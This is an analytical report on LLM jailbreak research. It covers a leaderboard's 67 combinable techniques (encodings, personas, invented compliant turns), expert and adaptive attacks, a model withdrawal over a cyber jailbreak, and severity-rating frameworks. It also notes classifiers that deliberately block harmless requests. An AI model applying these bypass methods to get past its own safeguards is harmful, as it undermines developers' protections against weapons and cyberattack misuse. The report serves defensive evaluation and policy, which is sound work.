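These models already blocked most ciphers on their own, so nested rewording was the harder problem. TERM nearly solved that problem on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 but made almost no difference on the three largest versions. Changes of three or four points are too small to distinguish from chance here.

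A defence that helps on average can also let through attacks that the model used to block. On Qwen3 14B, TERM blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded, but another 8.6% went from blocked to successful. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks and attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

### Why TERM's success doesn't prove a common cause

Dang and colleagues tested a weaker version of TERM on Llama 3.1 that could shrink the layer's contribution but not reverse it. This version still blocked 99% of ciphers, but it blocked only 5% of translated requests and none of the role-play attempts, less than the undefended model in both cases. If all jailbreaks disabled the same signal, one might expect the weaker version to help somewhat against all of them. A small disturbance may make a cipher harder to decode, in which case TERM would stop ciphers without restoring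 a refusal signal.

It is also unclear why TERM works. In a separate test, the researchers used a slightly different version of the control value, C, to flag prompts that scored high. With the threshold set to flag few harmless prompts, it detected almost none of the attacks. C therefore doesn't seem to measure danger directly, even though acting on it often blocks harmful answers. Dang and colleagues' plots show different jailbreaks in different regions of activation space, but they caution that the plots can't establish whether a shared direction exists.

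The evidence suggests that the families get past safeguards in different ways rather than through one shared cause. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to decode it, recognise the harm and act on that recognition, and a jailbreak can interfere at any of these points. The two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 already imply more than one mechanism. A single correction can restore refusal after several kinds of jailbreak, perhaps because refusal depends on a small group of related directions at the end of the process. This conclusion is tentative because the held-out tests may exaggerate the differences and the models are fairly small.

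The routes don't seem to match the three families either. Role play and automated rewording both leave a request readable, yet they had opposite effects on the harm and refusal signals in *HARC*. A case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), based on one expert's analysis, also found that rewritten instructions took a different route from several other attacks. A defence that works on one kind of rewording may therefore fail on another, so developers should test it on whole methods left out of its training.

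## Four developers' models against the same set of techniques

Developers' tests of their own safeguards are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own techniques, questions and graders. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran one set of jailbreaks against models from four developers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and hundreds more with an expert's help. It also found many for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

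### Sixty-seven techniques

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because developers usually block prompts that have circulated widely. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the forbidden request, for example inside a story. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or invented earlier turns in which the model complied. Seventeen change the form of the text by encoding it, translating it or turning it into an image. The last six are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer.

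The core strategies and most of the additions are rewording in a broad sense, since the language stays readable. The 17 changes of form are obfuscation. The test had no group for length and didn't vary it separately, although invented turns make the prompt longer and a follow-up that asks for more detail makes the answer longer.

A combination consists of one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one change of form and sometimes a follow-up. Changes of form are limited to one because two tend to make a prompt that the model can't read. That still leaves more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly, so the expert couldn't rely on a few favourites.

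The team left out an important class of attacks, those that adapt to the model's replies (such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking), because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

The 360 forbidden requests cover five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half are technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the purpose. Outside specialists reviewed these to remove any that would become harmless if someone dropped a few words. The specialists agreed less about the chemical and explosives requests, which overlap more with ordinary industrial work.

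### Three stages

Running 1,500 combinations on 360 requests would take 540,000 prompts per model. FAR.AI therefore tested in stages and treated each domain separately.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage uses 60,000 prompts per model, a ninth of the full number, and loses few good candidates. If requests are independent, a combination that works on 75% of them has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight, compared with about 6% for one that works on 20%. A combination that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

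OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini graded each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the original request, and how many harmful items from a prepared list it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks, so a long answer about meringues and gratins would probably have failed the second even if it contained enough listed items to pass the third.

### Universal jailbreaks and their cost

| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
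|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. The expert's success rate on Grok was 77%, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for random combinations. On Gemini it was 46%, about 26 times the random rate of 1.8%. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already found, since the domains where random combinations did best were also the ones where the expert did best.

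FAR.AI had tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier and found no universal jailbreaks for them either. In biology, ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's earlier Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), exaggerates in saying that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

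### What finding none can show

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 random disguises for soufflé requests and none is a universal jailbreak. The true share of disguises that work could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding none in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

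Statisticians call the shortcut p ≈ 3/n the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Up to about 0.3% of combinations could therefore be universal jailbreaks for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol without making the result surprising. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 don't lower this limit in any simple way, because the expert didn't choose them at random.

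If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker who picks at random needs about 334 tries on average to find one. Multiplying that by the cost of a try gives a lower bound on the average cost. Timm and colleagues' full formula is

cost = c · [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] · (V / W) · R.

Here c is the average price of one prompt. The attacker first tries each of the V combinations on K₁ = 8 requests, then tests the share s that do well enough on K = 103 requests, which is enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. W is the number of combinations expected to pass both tests, and R corrects for near-duplicates.

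Suppose each soufflé prompt costs 5 cents, 10% of 1,000 combinations get through the first test, and 10 pass both. Ignoring R, finding one costs

0.05 × (8 + 0.1 × 95) × 100 = $87.50.

If no combination passes either test, W would be zero and the formula would give an infinite cost, so FAR.AI sets W to 3, following the rule of three. This gives about $133, a third of the $400 spent on the unsuccessful search.

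Timm and colleagues give the same bound, $14,200, for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which they found nothing, although by this logic it should vary between them because prices differ. One of the twelve is Grok in biology, yet the averages in the table imply that the entire random search on Grok cost only about $3,650. The $14,200 therefore looks more like a common ceiling than an estimate for any particular model. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap in cost depends on this figure, so the counts, 63 and 18 against none, are firmer evidence.

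It is also a bound on an average, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of tries produce a universal jailbreak, an attacker has about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. Timm and colleagues' claim that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much is therefore too strong.

### Ten jailbreaks or one?

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 distinct jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, adding the random and expert results together. Many of these jailbreaks must be closely related, however, because they all draw on the same 67 techniques.

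The factor R allows for this. It starts from the overlap between two jailbreaks, which is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, after removing any that every combination has in common. If one soufflé jailbreak uses techniques A, B and C and another uses A, B and D, they share two out of four, so their overlap is 0.5. Suppose a third uses only E and F, and all three are equally reliable. The effective number of jailbreaks is the square of the count divided by the sum of all the overlaps, including the overlap of 1 that each jailbreak has with itself:

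3² / (3 + 2 × 0.5) = 9/4 = 2.25.

For three jailbreaks with an effective number of 2.25, R is 3/2.25, or about 1.33, so the estimated cost rises by a third. If the three jailbreaks were identical, their effective number would be 1 and the estimated cost would triple.

With this correction, and excluding biology, the estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak by random search is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The correction helps compare how many different weaknesses two models have, but it doesn't quite measure what an attacker would spend, because someone picking at random from the same 1,000 combinations finds one of three near-duplicates just as soon, on average, as one of three unrelated jailbreaks. The ranking of the models stayed the same when FAR.AI changed several of the formula's assumptions.

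### How much the grader missed

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the automated grading. After a second look at the disagreements, the grader matched the labels 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If those error rates applied to every combination, one that truly worked on a share r of requests would get a measured success rate of

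0.764r + 0.023(1 − r).

Reaching 75% would require an r of about 98%. The grader therefore made the universal-jailbreak test much harder to pass than it looks, and the true numbers for Grok and Gemini are probably higher.

In biology, the grader missed 33% of harmful answers and flagged no harmless ones, so a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67% on average, below the pass mark. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't fully explain it, since ten combinations did pass on Grok 4.3. Better filters probably also contributed. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without any jailbreak, all four developers' systems rejected at least 80% of them before the model wrote anything.

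The grader's miss rate for Claude and GPT is unknown, because it can only be measured on successful jailbreaks. The 600 answers included 200 from earlier versions of these models, but none of the 200 was a successful jailbreak.

FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that this makes little difference because the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve, but they cite Zhu and colleagues, who found only that it shrinks.

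### Filters account for much of the difference

Claude Fable 5's safeguards rejected every plain request in all five domains before the model could answer, so its result mostly reflects Anthropic's classifiers and shows little about how well the model itself would refuse. Google's and SpaceXAI's systems rejected none of the plain cyber requests at that stage. GPT-5.6 Sol's early filters rejected most biology and cyber requests but at most a fifth of those in the other domains. FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, so OpenAI's later layers or the model's own refusals must have stopped the rest.

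The test contained no harmless requests, so it can't show how much of this protection comes from strictness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the new safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier ones did, and acknowledges that this can get in the way of legitimate users. The same problem made Anthropic's 2024 system unusable as a product.

The test conditions differed slightly between models, but not in a way that favoured the winners. In the first stage, FAR.AI ran Claude and GPT at medium reasoning effort and Gemini and Grok at high effort. Higher effort usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. Gemini's answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, compared with 30,000 for Grok and 128,000 for Claude and GPT, but this limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers, so it can hardly have affected the results.

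OpenAI may also have benefited from having already seen some of FAR.AI's work. FAR.AI had red-teamed GPT-5 the year before, and says in its post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its disclosures led to fixes at both OpenAI and Google. But Google had therefore seen some of this work too, and its model did badly.

### A minimum standard, and the replies

FAR.AI published the 67 techniques and the rules for combining them as a minimum standard for safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing is meant to be more informative than passing, because a model that fails has weaknesses that other companies have already fixed using publicly described methods, while a model that passes may still be vulnerable to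 jailbreaks outside the list.

Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, placing independent filters before and after the model, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's. They advise developers to test combinations of techniques as well as single ones. They attribute the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which began at Anthropic in May 2025 and at OpenAI in July 2025.

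Rohin Shah, who directs AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, objected that the report is not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. His objection is fair for the counts, which treat every universal jailbreak alike, but less persuasive for the requests, which FAR.AI chose for their severity. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

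The ranking may already be out of date. The security company F5 runs its own index, which in August also had Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026). In a later edition, the newer Grok 4.7 was third (*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*).

### Why fixed prompts are easier to block

An older comparison, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 jailbreaks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, then added eight defences. The most successful jailbreak was a heuristic attack, which starts from a prompt someone has written and automatically searches for small changes that help. It worked 87% of the time on average and every time on DeepSeek-V3. A single filter, PromptGuard, could reduce its success rate to zero, which helps to explain how two models could stop all 1,500 combinations.

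The prompts it produced were all similar, so a filter that detected one could detect the rest. PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are more varied, still worked more than 15% of the time with all eight defences in place. Both adapt to the target's replies, and FAR.AI left out attacks of that kind.

A model can also learn to recognise a well-known prompt without any filter. In the same study, Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when the researchers asked them plainly but none when they used a popular role-play persona, evidently because it recognised the persona as an attack. The 39% also means that many of the questions, or the grading, were much milder than FAR.AI's, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

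The way answers are scored can produce the wrong ranking of models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 prompts to seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When they searched the answers for refusal phrases, Llama 3.1 8B looked the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 40.8%. When a language model graded the content, its rate was 18.4% and Mistral 7B was the most vulnerable. Much of the difference arose because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes and Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones, so at least 49 of its refusals were counted as successes.

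With the language model as grader, obfuscation had the highest success rate of the five kinds of attack, 62.3%. But the grader rated only 7.1% of the answers to obfuscated requests as fully harmful, and the rest of the successes as partial. Niloy and Rahaman describe these results as provisional. They hadn't validated the grader against human judgement, and it received only the first 500 characters of each answer, so it would have missed a recipe that came after a long introduction.

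They also tested paraphrasing as a defence, with each model restating the user's prompt before answering it. The success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral. With 20 prompts per model, the rise is only two extra successes. The fall is too large to dismiss as easily, though both figures come from the faulty phrase search.

### The same model under expert attack

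FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreak. But a few days earlier, OpenAI had reported in its system card that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests. The Institute attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and found such jailbreaks every time, although OpenAI made improvements after each round. Some kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and developed ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

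The institute had far more help than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate reports of what the classifiers had flagged, so "within hours" is not an estimate of how long a criminal would need.

OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks the institute had reported and worked to block them before launch. The card doesn't report a final round in which the institute confirmed the fixes, and the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. So it is unclear whether OpenAI removed the underlying weakness or only blocked the known examples.

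OpenAI's own tests have the same limitation. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak tax was under 1%. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes. That last result covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about. Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

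In another test, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. The examples were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. The gap is consistent with the institute's experience that cyber safeguards are easier to get past.

Expert attacks have become harder over time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the GPT-5 period, the institute's Xander Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every system it had tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributed the increase to engineering work, since a model's general ability was almost unrelated to how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of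 the variation).

### Why one test doesn't predict the other

An expert can use each failure to decide what to try next, which isn't possible with a fixed list of techniques. Suppose a jailbreak works only if the user gets five choices right, each with 20 options. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations, so 1,000 random tries have about a 0.03% chance of including the right one. But if the user can see after each try whether one particular choice was right, they can work out the choices one at a time, in at most 100 tries.

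Real safeguards rarely give such clear signals, but even a partial signal can greatly reduce the search. OpenAI gave the institute a partial signal in reports showing what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider may see only whether the system blocked a request at once or cut off the answer halfway.

The two tests of GPT-5.6 also differed in other ways. FAR.AI sent single requests with at most a scripted follow-up, whereas the institute's jailbreaks worked over long, multi-step tasks. The institute could invent new techniques, while FAR.AI was limited to its 67. And FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Any of these differences could explain why the institute found universal jailbreaks and FAR.AI didn't, so the results don't conflict.

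Letting an attacker adapt over a longer conversation can change which models look safest. In Cisco's tests, according to Help Net Security, single-prompt attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded relatively often, but longer attacks succeeded only about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. That put it ahead of the Claude models, which had been the strongest against single prompts. Reasoning settings also matter, since turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, from 88%. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning level, so its results may understate the risk for anyone who uses a lower one.

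Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) concludes that single-prompt results can't replace tests of longer conversations. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in that conclusion, but its figures support it. OpenAI says its next model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, though this is the company's own assessment.

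## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5: when is a reworded request a serious jailbreak?

FAR.AI's test, published with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. A month earlier, US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw the model over a jailbreak it considered minor. The dispute was over how serious it is when a user gets a model to do work that both defenders and attackers of computer systems need.

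### From release to return

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and that the government had not objected.

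On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials and shared a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's warning reportedly came from its chief executive, Andy Jassy (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

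Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter announcing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

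On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. In a letter quoted in *Fables return and fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What Amazon found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes in general terms how Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. If so, the technique was closer to rewording than to obfuscation, because the requests were readable and looked normal.

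Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to the new model. In its tests, several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what attackers already had. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced, since a researcher who wants to prove that a bypass exists can stop at a modest example. Anthropic also doesn't say how much guidance the other models got, and a flaw is easier for a model to find when someone has pointed it to the right code.

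The government based its case more on the model's abilities than on those particular outputs. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they had not passed the bar that Mythos set. On this view, only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos-level abilities, so a way around them was worrying even if the first outputs obtained that way were routine. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" in handling the release.

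The government has not published evidence that this gap led to anything dangerous, and a general worry about gaps doesn't show that it did. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. Nolan writes that it was unclear why they thought so, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter. Anthropic and the government were already disputing military uses of Claude, although Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks after the order, the severity of the jailbreak was still contested, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

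### When defenders and attackers ask the same question

An answer classifier can look for soufflé recipes because a usable one is recognizable no matter who asked for it. Finding vulnerabilities is different because the same report can help both a defender and an attacker. If a restaurant has banned soufflés, it might ask the model to check 200 egg recipes for any that are one step away from being a soufflé. A useful report names those recipes and the missing step. Someone who wants to bake a soufflé could send the same recipes with the same question, and the report would tell them everything they needed.

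A classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together helps against private codes, but it can't solve this problem, because the conversation doesn't show who is asking or whether they have permission. A user can easily claim permission, as LayerX showed in April by telling Claude that it was running an authorised test.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. Work is "dual use" if it is useful to both defenders and attackers.

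| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated break-ins, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
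| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Vulnerability finding appears in both of the middle categories, and the line between them moves whenever another company releases a better model. The line must also be hard for a classifier to apply, because a request to check some code looks the same whether the flaw is obvious or one that only a leading expert would notice. The difference may not be clear until the model has found the flaw.

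### The safety margin

Anthropic responds to this uncertainty by blocking requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin can limit what a jailbreak achieves. Suppose a classifier scores soufflé requests from 0 to 1, and those that would yield a recipe score at least 0.7. Without a margin, the developer blocks everything from 0.7 upwards. A user finds a rewording that lowers every score by 0.25, so a recipe request that scored 0.85 now scores 0.60 and gets through. With a margin that starts at 0.3, the classifier still blocks that request. The rewording only gets milder questions through, such as one about egg foam whose score drops from 0.45 to 0.20.

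Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, because what gets through is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, ranks between a minor jailbreak and a universal one. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor, including Amazon's.

The margin protects only against rewordings that lower the score by less than the margin itself. A rewording that lowered scores by 0.6 would get the recipe through as well. Skilled testers seem to have found something stronger than Amazon did. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Yet Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the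 institute's jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal, or if Anthropic had fixed it before launch.

### A new classifier and a government test

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained another classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

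Anthropic itself says that other models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, blocking the technique on Fable 5 may have done more to end the dispute than to reduce danger. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts there were or how far they departed from Amazon's wording, so the figure isn't evidence of how the classifier would handle a new rewording.

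The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that this review took place before the controls were lifted. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement about the earlier set would support Anthropic's claim that the original problem was small, especially because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. But we have only Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded, and it gives no success rates, so it is weaker evidence than a published test.

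Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, tasks that its own table lists as benign, but it doesn't give a rate. It plans to reduce these false positives over time.

### A severity scale from 0 to 4

Neither side had an agreed way to say how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

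- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds it up.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they have it.
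- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores, G + B + W + D, determines a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if a fix is unlikely soon.

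Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale because, if each point stands for a fixed multiple of risk, adding points multiplies the risks. But a zero in a sum doesn't cancel the other scores, so the draft has a separate rule that if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

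Above zero, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A soufflé jailbreak that gives a moderate gain and is easy to find and use might score 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Another that produces a far better recipe but takes an expert to find and use might score 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. Both get the same provisional level. That is defensible for ranking overall risk, but it doesn't show whether the danger comes from what the jailbreak yields or from how many people can use it.

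The appendix to the draft applies the scale to Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. In the hypothetical 2021 cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw when no other tool can, so the capability gain is high. In the present-day case, the model does the same thing, but every scanner already detects the flaw, so the gain is zero and the rating drops to CJS-0. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless example of a database attack taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

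A rating therefore needs a date, and it also depends on other companies' safeguards. If a rival's model will explain something to anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets the same explanation from Claude adds nothing and scores zero.

By Anthropic's account of what Amazon found, the jailbreak produced no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. An official who believed that the technique would also work on harder tasks would score both gain and breadth higher. The scale can show where the two disagree, but someone would have to try the technique on the harder tasks to settle the matter. It matters who runs that test, because Anthropic has an obvious interest in a low score and helped write the rule that would produce one.

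CNAS proposes that the government assess jailbreaks through a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. The agencies would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and rate it. The four criteria are universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, how widely the method has spread, and depth. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, although the UK institute needed days, not hours, to extend its jailbreak to longer tasks.

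### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but reports no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

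| | Anthropic's draft, July | Forum's version 1.0, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, 0 to 4 | Capability gain, 0 to 3 |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope, 0 to 3 |
| Effort to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment, 0 to 3 |
| Effort to obtain | Discoverability | Ease of discovery, 0 to 3 |
| How the scores combine | A sum sets a minimum level | Separate scores for severity and likelihood are added |
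| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The most important change is that capability gain now sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should keep an easy, well-known jailbreak with a small gain from rating as high as one with a large gain. Scoring severity and likelihood separately also lets readers see which of the two accounts for a rating.

The top score for capability gain also has a different meaning in the Forum's version, where it goes to a jailbreak that leaves the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. In the terms of the earlier experiments, such a jailbreak has a jailbreak tax close to zero.

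Both frameworks measure gain against what is already available. Getting a model to flood a website with traffic would normally score zero, because attackers can already buy that service. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero may still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through their usual policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 (also reported by Kumari in *Explained*) and advises against relying on the framework before then.

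### Nowhere safe to report a jailbreak

Developers can only rate the jailbreaks they hear about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have no safe way to report one. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that cover even problems the company has fixed. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using rubrics that participants can't see.

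Barton-Cooper had tried private reporting in October 2025, when he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Posting such a jailbreak publicly might get more attention, but it would also let anyone use the method before the company had fixed it.

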